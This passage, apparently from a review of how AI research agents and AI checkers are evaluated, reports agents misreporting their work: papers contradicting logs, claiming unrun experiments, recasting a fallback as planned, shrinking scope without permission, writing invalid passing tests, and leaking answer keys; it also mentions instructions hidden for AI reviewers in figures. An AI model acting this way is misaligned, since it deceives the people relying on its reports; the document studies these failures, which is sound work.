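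Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. Some require a better method, such as one that reconstructs an unknown function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent must first decide which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and then find the answer.

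Each agent received the original paper with its code and data. It had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a machine with eight high-end GPUs. The researchers restarted an agent up to five times after it stopped, so that it could review and improve its work. Each agent had to submit a paper, the code and the logs of its runs.

### Integrity, completeness and sufficiency

One of the problems comes from plasma physics. Two laser beams that cross in a magnetised plasma can exchange energy, and a simplified theory predicts how much. The agent has to find where the theory stops matching detailed particle simulations. The rubric for this problem includes these items:

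| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The paper gives a true account of the work | If runs used several seeds, "are all seeds reported (not just favorable ones)?" |
| Completeness | The agent has delivered everything needed for grading | "Does the paper contain a compute-cost paragraph?" |
| Sufficiency | The work meets the scientist's standard for success | Does each part of the boundary "have stated statistical support"? |

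Lee and colleagues don't label the last two items by test, but each clearly fits the definition next to it. The scientist had to add a note to the first item explaining that "seed" meant the starting value for random numbers, because experiments of this kind also use seed lasers.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every item four times using the paper, code and logs. A submission passed an item if at least three of the four verdicts were positive, and passed a test only if it passed every item. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues analysed the released verdicts in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). Their totals work out to about 79 items per submission, about 18 of which concern integrity.

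### Results by agent

None of the 135 submissions passed all three tests. On integrity, 114 failed. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none met the scientist's standard. Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, in which a submission passes a test if it satisfies at least 90% of the items. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed:

| Agent | Integrity, all items | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
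|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues don't report how many submissions passed all three tests at the 90% level, but the number can't be more than eight: four from GPT-6 Astra, three from Claude Opus 5.5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

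They are also inconsistent about which agents they tested. In describing the setup, they mention nine agents but name only seven, leaving out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both appear in the results, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found all nine in the released files. The researchers describe the agents as the frontier in August 2026, but the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* lists September release dates for the two omitted models. They probably added these two late, which would explain why parts of the paper still refer to 105 submissions (seven agents times 15) and describe GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent to pass on integrity.

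Apart from integrity problems, the most common problem was missing files or records, such as a dated plan written before the runs. The judge found this in 128 submissions, departures from the required method in 120, weak analysis in 104 and missed scientific targets in 83. GPT-6 Astra missed scientific targets in 9 of its 15 papers, about as often as the Claude models, so its lead seems to come more from accurate and complete reporting than from better scientific results.

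The same models do much better on problems that someone has already solved. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks with known solutions, taken from scientists' own work. Snorkel AI lists success rates of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Open problems are probably harder, but the requirement to pass about 79 items also explains part of the gap.

### Papers that misdescribe the work

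The judge found 90 submissions in which the paper did not match its code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 that claimed work the agent had not done. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

Lee and colleagues call the 114 failed submissions "not honest", which is too strong for some of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples in which a paper claims 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, or ten random seeds where the agent ran nine. Such errors mislead readers but are less serious than an invented experiment, and the strict test does not distinguish between the two.

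Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the failures arose. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but, instead of fixing the problem, wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two problem sizes, but its launch script left out four runs at the smaller size. It built its completeness check from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent never detected the four missing runs.

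On the plasma problem, Kimi K3 tested its scaled-down simulation against a published result. The simulation gave 0.256 where the published value was 1.106, which was outside the tolerance of 0.35 that the agent had set. The agent had planned to adjust the simulation once and test again, but it compared only the trends instead and described this fallback as part of the original plan.

In another run, GLM-5.3 made a plain coding error. Its code computed the variance inflation factor as 1/R² instead of 1/(1 − R²), and the agent's self-check accepted it. This factor measures how much the overlap between variables increases the uncertainty of an estimate. For R² = 0.5 both formulas give 2, but for R² = 0.9 the correct value is 10 and the code gives 1.1.

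### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number can be real output from an agent's code and still be false as reported, because it comes from a different experiment. To measure how often this happens, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity that the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all.

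These are some of the misattributed numbers:

| Reported in the paper | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new quantum method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| A relative error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| A gate overhead of 1.57 times | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

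In the first case, a reader would credit the new method with an accuracy that only the older one had reached.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in those papers. With the same weighting, roughly a quarter of the numbers in the first sample and a third in the second lacked support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that unsupported numbers are typically misattributed rather than invented.

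The 81% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the researchers changed the reported numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a "wrong source" too. What the numbers matched matters more. The researchers say that only a few matched an unrelated line, such as a timer, and that the rest matched related quantities, which does suggest careless reporting, but they give no counts.

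Because of the same coincidences, searching the files for the value alone would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues instead wrote a program that compares the words around a number with its label in the results file. It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and human labelers judged 78 of those to be supported. However, it certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper, and most of the rest are also correct, so a missing certificate does not mean the number is wrong.

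### Conditions drafted by an AI

Each scientist gave a short description of the follow-up and the criteria for success. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a task description and rubrics, which the scientists then edited. They made 112 edits in total. At least 30 of these concerned a single problem, on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip, so the other problems averaged fewer than six each.

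Some edits only change the wording, while others correct the science. The draft of the problem about reconstructing functions listed two methods as part of a software package that does not contain them. In the draft of the quantum chip problem, the agent had to pick a plasma effect and then add an interaction between qubits to reproduce it. The scientist reversed the order, because nobody knows in advance which effect a given interaction can describe.

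A small number of edits could mean that the draft was good or that the scientist read it quickly. At least one mistake seems to remain. The draft for the quantum chip problem claimed that the added ZZ interaction moves the chip out of the states with a single excitation. It can't, because it changes the energies of states but not the number of excitations. The scientist corrected this claim in two places, but an edited rule on the agent's conduct still requires logs that show such a transfer. If the original model also keeps the number of excitations fixed, as seems likely, no correct simulation could satisfy the rule. This is the same kind of fault as SciCode's wrong reference answers, and it would make an honest submission look untrustworthy.

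### A judge that was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own 15, and gave itself the highest integrity score, with 97.8% of the items passed. Lee and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that its grading is reliable, but neither rules out a bias towards its own work.

Two AI judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. This consistency is a good reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, but a consistent judge could repeat the same mistake each time.

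The scientists also criticised three AI-written follow-ups to each original paper, without knowing which agent had written which. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. Where the rubrics covered a scientist's point, agreement averaged 80% on major weaknesses and 69% on scientific quality. But almost all of these points were probably negative, and a judge that failed every paper would have matched those too. The comparison therefore can't show whether the judge would recognise a good paper. It also included no papers by GPT-6 Astra.

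Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same prompt and rubrics. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with 6 for the official judge, but it also failed 17 of the 24 that the official judge had failed. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight ones last. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which may reflect bias or chance.

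The program that traces numbers uses no language model, so it provides a further check. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% in those of the other seven agents. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from just four papers, but its lead on integrity is probably real. The total of 114 failures, however, depends heavily on the choice of judge.

### No human papers for comparison

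Lee and colleagues graded no papers written by people, so nobody knows how often a competent scientist would pass. The rate could be low. If a scientist had an independent 99% chance of satisfying each of 79 items, 45% of their papers would pass every item. At 97% per item, 9% would pass. Failures would probably cluster, as in SciCode, so the real rates would be somewhat higher. The maintainers who reviewed Python patches blind also rejected many human-written ones that their projects had already accepted.

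The result of zero out of 135 is therefore a poor measure of how far the agents are from human scientists. The specific faults are more informative, because an experiment that never ran is a serious fault in anyone's paper. A useful next step would be for the scientists to carry out a few of the follow-ups themselves and submit their papers to the same judge, mixed in with the AI papers.

### Reviews with access to code and logs

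In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. Three agents from early 2026 chose their own research questions in 13 areas of computer science and wrote 117 papers. An AI reviewer first scored only the manuscripts, from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and the researchers also inspected all the papers.

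| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Drop with code and logs | Papers that contradict their files | Papers with faulty references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 0.86 | 77% | 72% |

Judging from the manuscripts alone, the reviewer rated Claude Code's papers as highly as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which averaged 5.42. But it barely distinguished good papers from bad, giving accepted human papers 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. Human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02. After the full inspection, Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 AI-written papers was good enough for a top conference.

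The drop in scores can't be attributed to seeing the code alone, because the reviewers and their instructions changed at the same time. Scores for Claude Code and Kimi Code fell by about the same amount, although Kimi Code's papers contradicted their files more than twice as often. The human papers never went through the second kind of review, so their scores might have dropped too. The mismatch rates are firmer evidence because anyone with the files can check them. Codex had few mismatches partly because it attempted less, and it often presented its work as a small pilot study.

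### Reasoning as well as results

Code and logs show what an agent did, but not whether it had good reasons for its conclusion. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. In one task, the agent has to identify the ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. For a sample of runs, an AI labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and marked how the steps were connected. The researchers could then search for patterns, such as a hypothesis the agent never tested.

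Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the sampled runs and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. They were also unreliable on the harder tasks, with less than a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row at identifying ions in solution or molecules from their spectra.

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% is the share of 619 tasks in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. This is not an error rate, and a long run offers many chances to ignore evidence. Agents ignored evidence least often (60%) in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. They did so most often (82%) in routine workflows, where the best agents got nearly everything right, so skipping a result in routine work may often be harmless.

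The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are also old by now. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps, and people checked its labels on only 25 runs, though they agreed with it closely. Ríos-García and colleagues did not analyse human scientists in the same way. Their method relies on the reasoning an agent writes down, which may differ from how it reached its answer.

A more direct approach is to check whether a conclusion still holds when conditions change. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had coding agents try to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 8 of 28 attempts, the agent's result looked right but rested on incorrect reasoning that failed under other conditions. A scientist can run this kind of test without reading the agent's reasoning, for instance by changing the particle energy and rerunning the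 code.

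## Automated checkers in place of experts

Agents now produce research faster than experts can review it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents wrote research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs within weeks, and estimates that its authors would need months to review them fully. AI reviewers are the obvious substitute, and some conferences already use them. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, added an AI review for 22,977 papers.

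But someone has to check the errors that automated checkers flag. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers using language models generate them faster than he can check them.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of wrong results that a checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of all results that are wrong:

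precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 results (5%) are wrong, and a checker has 99% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. On average, it flags 49.5 of the wrong results and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its precision is therefore 49.5 out of 144.5, or 34%.

Such a checker is still useful because an expert can read about 145 results instead of 1,000, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the unflagged results is wrong. But only 34.3% of the flagged results are wrong, so the expert can't simply trust an alarm. Catching every error would raise that share only to 34.5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 84%.

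The base rate can also change as people adopt AI checkers. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that 39 of 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026 (5.95%) had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Only 2 of 137 preprints from August and September (1.46%) had one. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop, though two cases are too few for a reliable rate.

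The checker from the example would have a precision of 39% at the earlier rate and 13% at the later one. Its recall would probably fall too, because the remaining errors are the ones that authors' own AI checks missed.

### The CRED benchmark

The most impressive recall figures come from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) wanted to check 1,000 AI-generated papers on the effects of public policies, too many to review by hand. They drew up a list of error types, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), and tested how many such errors AI checkers find.

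In their example, a paper claims that a policy had an effect of 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02, based on data from the US Census Bureau. A checker can look for the data download in the code and confirm that the program ran the regression the paper describes. It can also check whether the reported numbers are consistent. An effect of 15 points with a p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 6.4 points. If the results table gives 9, the p-value should be about 0.10, and the effect is not significant at the usual 5% level.

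In early 2025, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of a checker that found half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single known error. Evaluators can hardly know that a paper has exactly one error unless they planted it, so this is a test on planted errors. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as many of the AI-written follow-up papers in *Into the Unknown* did. The figure also covers only the types of error on the CRED list, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to keep revising.

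Precision is harder to measure than recall because a person has to judge the alarms. When a checker flags something other than the error planted in a paper, it may be a false alarm or a real mistake that nobody planted. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the alarms, but they measured precision on Codex 5.5 high, the model with the best recall when they chose it. The 99% recall was measured on its successor. A newer model can find more errors partly by raising more alarms, so one model's precision can't safely be combined with another's recall.

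They also found that the checkers' stated confidence is too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers can skip human review. This matters as much as recall, because a checker saves expert time only if experts can skip some of the work.

### Planted and natural errors

Evaluators usually plant an error by changing correct work, so the error may contradict something nearby. For example, if an evaluator halves the diffusivity in a heat simulation, the code no longer matches the paper's description. An author who misread the definition of diffusivity would probably repeat the mistake throughout, leaving a checker fewer contradictions to find.

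Results on natural errors are lower. Dong cites a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues, based on errors serious enough to need a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and no model's precision exceeded 6.1%. Some alarms counted as false may have pointed to real errors that nobody had reported.

Much of the gap to 99% comes from the age of the models, since the best recall on CRED in early 2025 was only about 30%. A fairer comparison is with an early 2026 study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, also cited by Dong, in which the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. At around the same time, the best models on CRED found about 83% of errors. The two tests cover different fields and kinds of error, so this only suggests that natural errors are harder to find.

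Checkers that catch most planted errors can also raise many false alarms. In Chelate and Heuer's study of statistical scripts, AI reviewers found nearly all the planted flaws but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. If 5% of scripts were flawed, about 10–24% of the scripts those reviewers flagged would actually contain flaws.

Precision on natural errors can be much higher than this. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a GPT-5 checker on published AI papers. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or claims that contradict the reported results. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 83.2%. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five were real. With so few flags,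 the true precision could be as low as 55%, since at that rate all five would be right about 5% of the time.

Neither result measures recall. Experts who examine only the alarms never see the errors that the checker missed.

### A claim of 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The announcement described an audit of 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that this audit only screened for signs such as retractions, copied text and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, an average of 1.3 per paper.

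Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked a colleague, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey, to examine a few of the checker's claims about papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 simulation of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies relates to their mass. Astronomers estimate this amount from a galaxy's light using formulas called calibrations, which can give different results. According to the checker, the simulation matched observations only because the authors had mixed calibrations across periods of cosmic history.

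Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He also objected that the checker's "correct" version gave too much weight to one calibration, when the field generally avoids relying on any single one. Torrey had coauthored one of the papers that criticise the original claim, so he had little reason to defend it. His objection shows that a checker's precision depends on what counts as an error, because a checker that treats every overstatement as a major error will report many of them.

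They also examined the checker's claim that, in a method for simulating exploding stars, a correction applied separately to each neighbouring patch of gas breaks the exact conservation of momentum. Unlike the dispute over calibrations, this claim can be tested directly, by simulating an explosion in gas at rest and checking whether the total momentum of all the patches stays at zero. A checker's claim is much easier to settle when it comes with such a calculation.

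Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the AI's own mistakes and that experts could spot them quickly. The few cases he describes show that some alarms were wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because Torrey chose papers he knew instead of a random sample. Handmer does not appear to have published a reply or corrections. Specialists could estimate the share of alarms that are correct to within about 10 percentage points by judging a random sample of 100. At two hours per alarm, this would take 200 hours, while checking all 872 would take one person most of a working year.

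### What limits an automated audit

Dong measured recall and false alarms together. In the system Dong tested, fixed programs check whatever they can, and an AI auditor from a different company than the author's model reads the work. The auditor can read the same item several times, and an item counts as flagged if any reading raises a serious objection. The last column below shows what the precision would be if 5% of the items were wrong:

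| Material | Readings | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 9% |
| General code, three groups of auditors | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 7% |
| Scientific code, task described as one step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 14% |
| Scientific code, task described as one step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Scientific code, task described as the whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% | 6% |
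| Data tables | 4 | 46.4% | 2.9% | 46% |
| Data tables, with a fixed program | 4 | 80.0% | 2.9% | 60% |

Recall on general code looks low partly because the faulty programs had already passed a set of visible tests, which screened out programs with obvious bugs. More readings found more errors but also raised more false alarms, so precision fell.

Small changes to the instructions also affected the auditor's results. When Dong described the task as one step of a scientific problem instead of the whole problem, false alarms fell by almost half, because the auditor had been objecting that a single function did not solve the whole problem. On general code, the auditor flagged 10 of 56 faulty programs in a single reading. With one added sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25, though false alarms may also have increased.

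Some specifications don't settle what the program should do, so no reader can detect the resulting errors. Two AI raters judged that 44 of the 57 faulty programs that none of three groups of auditors flagged had this problem. SciCode's unstated conventions created the same problem. Dong also relied on SciCode's original tests to decide which scientific programs were faulty, so some of the apparent misses and false alarms may be due to mistakes in the tests.

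The auditor's false-alarm rate can mislead in the other direction, making the auditor look less accurate than it is. In the test on reported results, where it found most of the errors that consistency checks could not detect, it also flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items. Dong read all 12 objections and found that 8 were right, which left 4 real false alarms. Dong had introduced the 8 faults by accident while building the items, for example by giving a quantity the wrong unit.

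Programs and models complemented each other on the data tables. Dong took tables of physical measurements and introduced faults into 140 samples of 120 rows each. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of them and flagged none of 140 clean samples. The AI auditor caught 65, including 20 that the program had missed. In one of those 20, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres. This is impossible, because the largest radius must be at least 135 picometres and the average therefore at least 45. Dong had deliberately mixed up the units.

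The auditor missed all 20 samples with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the outcomes. Finding these faults requires comparing many rows, which is easier with a program than by reading. The samples were small, the faults were planted, and AI models made every rating that required judgment, so the exact rates may not carry over to real research data.

### Reviewers that run the code

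A much larger experiment compared reviewing studies by reading them with reviewing them by running code. For *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies tested small language models, so reviewers could check the results by running code. In *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) dates the preprint to 19 November 2026.

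In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), the agents founded their own journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these openly described the limitation, so they could hardly distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones.

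When funding for the referees temporarily ran out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious fault in each. One program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

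A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' sense of what was serious therefore had some value, but it was not reliable enough for an author to accept every major criticism or ignore every minor one.

Running code did not help the agents interpret their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was none. An estimated effect of 5 points with a margin of error of 10 is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of 15. A script can confirm both numbers without revealing that the conclusion is wrong. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

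### Settling an alarm

Fixed programs can already take over checks with an exact answer, such as whether a number in the paper matches the results file, whether the units agree and whether the code gives the same output when rerun. In Dong's tests on results and data, these programs flagged none of the 214 clean items. When a program does flag an item, anyone can reproduce the alarm, so settling it seldom takes an expert.

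AI checkers are best used to find possible errors that they or another program can test. Each reported error should come with a short script, a failing test or a worked calculation. The separate tester in the finite element study worked this way when it sent failed tests back to the coder. Yang's judge agent likewise rejected numerical methods for stated mathematical reasons, which a specialist can check. If a test confirms the error, the agent can often fix it without waiting for a person. A test that doesn't confirm the error is weaker evidence than one that does, because the script may test the wrong thing.

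A second AI checker can also reduce false alarms. If two checkers each had 99% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and made their mistakes independently, accepting only alarms that both raised would increase precision from 34% to 84%. In practice their mistakes overlap, so the gain is smaller. Maier notes that many of the 936 agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. Torres describes a protein design team with a separate reviewer agent, which helped but did not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. Torres also mentions researchers who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their published figures, and one such instruction could mislead several checkers at once.

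Experts are still needed when checking an alarm requires information that is not in the files. Torrey had to know which calibrations astronomers trust, and only someone familiar with an experiment may know that a variable was recorded after the outcome. Experts also have to decide how much an error matters and whether a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Even the AI grader of the follow-up papers used conditions that scientists had edited and approved.

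Experts should also check a random sample of the results that the checker did not flag, since this is the only direct way to estimate how many natural errors it misses. The sample has to be large. In the example with a 5% base rate, a checker with 50% recall would leave about 3% of the unflagged results wrong, so an expert who read 20 of them would have a better than even chance of finding no errors.

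## Reports from scientific use

Some scientists who use coding agents have published accounts of what went wrong and how they noticed. These mostly agree with the experiments: the most troublesome errors produced plausible results that passed weak tests. The accounts don't establish how common such errors are, because people tend to write up the projects that succeeded.

In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected eight projects, most of them in genomics. The report was published in July 2026 by OpenAI, which sells Codex, one of the agents used. Both lead authors work for OpenAI, and its employees wrote or co-wrote three of the eight case studies. Li and colleagues checked some of the public code but did not repeat every benchmark, so the numbers below are the teams' own. It is also slightly unclear which tools the teams used. OpenAI's summary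 of the same title (2026) lists five projects that used Codex alone and three that combined it with Anthropic's Claude Code, but one of the teams names only Claude Code.

### Rewriting a program that biologists depend on

That team rewrote STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of RNA sequence, called reads, come from in a genome. Many laboratories rely on STAR, but it no longer seems to be actively maintained. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to translate more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ into Rust.

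To check it, they ran both programs on the same 10,000 yeast reads and compared five properties of each result, such as the position in the genome. Excluding ties that STAR breaks at random, the programs agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads.

The agent had been stuck at about 90% because several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse and the agent undid the fix. The team then let it add debugging output to STAR as well and traced individual reads through both programs to the point where they diverged. One recurring error was using ≥ where STAR uses >, similar to the mistake that dropped 184 eyes from the clinical analysis.

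Agreement of 99.8% on five properties does not show that the others match. When the team ran the new program inside a standard analysis pipeline, they found that it had added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average. It had also left out information that another program needs to estimate gene activity. In addition, yeast is an easy test because few of its genes contain introns, and reads that span an intron are among the hardest to place.

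Philip Ewels of the company Seqera used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools into one program, RustQC. On a sample of 186 million reads, the running time fell from 15.5 hours to 15 minutes. The first version took days to write, and making its output match that of the old tools took another month. Ewels checked the program by comparing outputs on real data from several organisms rather than reading the code line by line. Many errors appeared only with large files. The agent nearly always detected the small numerical differences, but tended to call them "acceptable" and move on. Agents in the follow-up paper benchmark similarly detected missed requirements, but reported the shortfall and moved on.

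### Faulty code with a correlation of 0.991

GPT-5.2 rewrote bayesm, an R package for statistical models of consumer choice, in Rust with less than five hours of an engineer's time. Because the package uses random sampling, two correct versions never give identical numbers. The team therefore accepted estimates within 0.25 posterior standard deviations (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of the original. In the main test, on choices between digital cameras, the largest gap was 0.237 posterior standard deviations, and the Rust version ran 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original.

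The team then had agents add two features, and both were wrong at first. One uses decision trees to relate people's preferences to their characteristics. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of an existing program, yet 11 of 14 coefficients had averages outside the tolerance, one of them by 1.2 standard deviations. Doubling every prediction or adding 5 to each would leave the correlation unchanged, so it could not detect errors in overall level or scale. The agents had used a single fixed constant in place of a rule that adapts to each coefficient.

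The evidence that the repair worked is incomplete. The team reports that changing the old constant no longer affects the result, which shows only that the program has stopped using it. They don't say how many of the 14 coefficients now fall within the tolerance.

The other feature was a new sampler, an algorithm that draws random values from the range of plausible parameters. It should take large steps for parameters with a wide range and small steps for those with a narrow one, but the agents had inverted the scale. The sampler still passed on one model because all the parameters had similar ranges. It failed on another, in which one range was about nine times as wide as the others. The finite element agents that tested their solvers only on cubes made the same kind of mistake.

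A second fault in the sampler distorted an estimate of how people's preferences vary. The comparison of averages missed it, but simulation-based calibration did not. This test has four steps:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the model's prior, the distribution it assumes before seeing data.
2. Simulate data with that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.

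If the sampler is correct, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. With 99 independent draws, each of the 100 possible ranks has a 1% probability. The faulty sampler's ranks clustered towards one end. After the repairs, the team ran 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model and found no such pattern.

Calibration needs no reference answer, so it partly avoids the test-oracle problem. But if the agent misread the model and built the same mistake into both the simulator and the sampler, calibration would not detect it.

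### Tests that misled the agents

In other projects the tests were wrong. An agent writing svb, a library that compresses DNA sequencing signals, produced tests that passed but were not valid. The developer caught the errors by reading the code after every round. During work on HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into real sequencing data, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agents modified the program in response.

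A second agent sometimes helped. The developers of MHCflurry, which predicts which protein fragments the immune system can detect, had Claude Code and Codex take turns writing and reviewing code. The two agents caught different errors, which is consistent with the finite element experiment that used a separate tester. But the reviews sometimes led to unnecessary additions that introduced new bugs.

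Only one project needed essentially no human checking. GPT-5.2 and later GPT-5.6 made a DNA read simulator about 31% faster, and the agent built its own tests. The new version's output had to match the old version's byte for byte, which is the easiest standard for a machine to check.

### Who maintains the new code

Agents make it easy to rewrite a program, but someone still has to fix the new version's bugs for years. Li and colleagues warn that many similar rewrites could divide users and spread expert attention so thinly that nobody validates any version well enough for real use. Old programs also have undocumented behaviour that other software depends on, and often only the maintainers know about it. The report therefore recommends contacting the maintainers well before a rewrite is ready.

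The projects handled this differently. The MHCflurry developers released the new version as part of the original project. The STAR rewrite went to scverse, a consortium that maintains biology software, so that its future does not depend on one person. The developer of FastQC, another quality-control tool, did not want a Rust rewrite to replace the original. Ewels then carried the improvements over to the original Java code and made it three times as fast, the same speedup as the rewrite, so users could have had the speed without a second program. It is too early to know whether anyone will still maintain the new code in five years.

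### An attempt at autonomous papers

The teams in OpenAI's report mostly had an older program to compare with, but another team, which tried in 2025 to produce whole research papers automatically, usually did not. It built six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro to develop ideas, plan experiments and evaluate results, and used Claude Code to write the programs and the papers.

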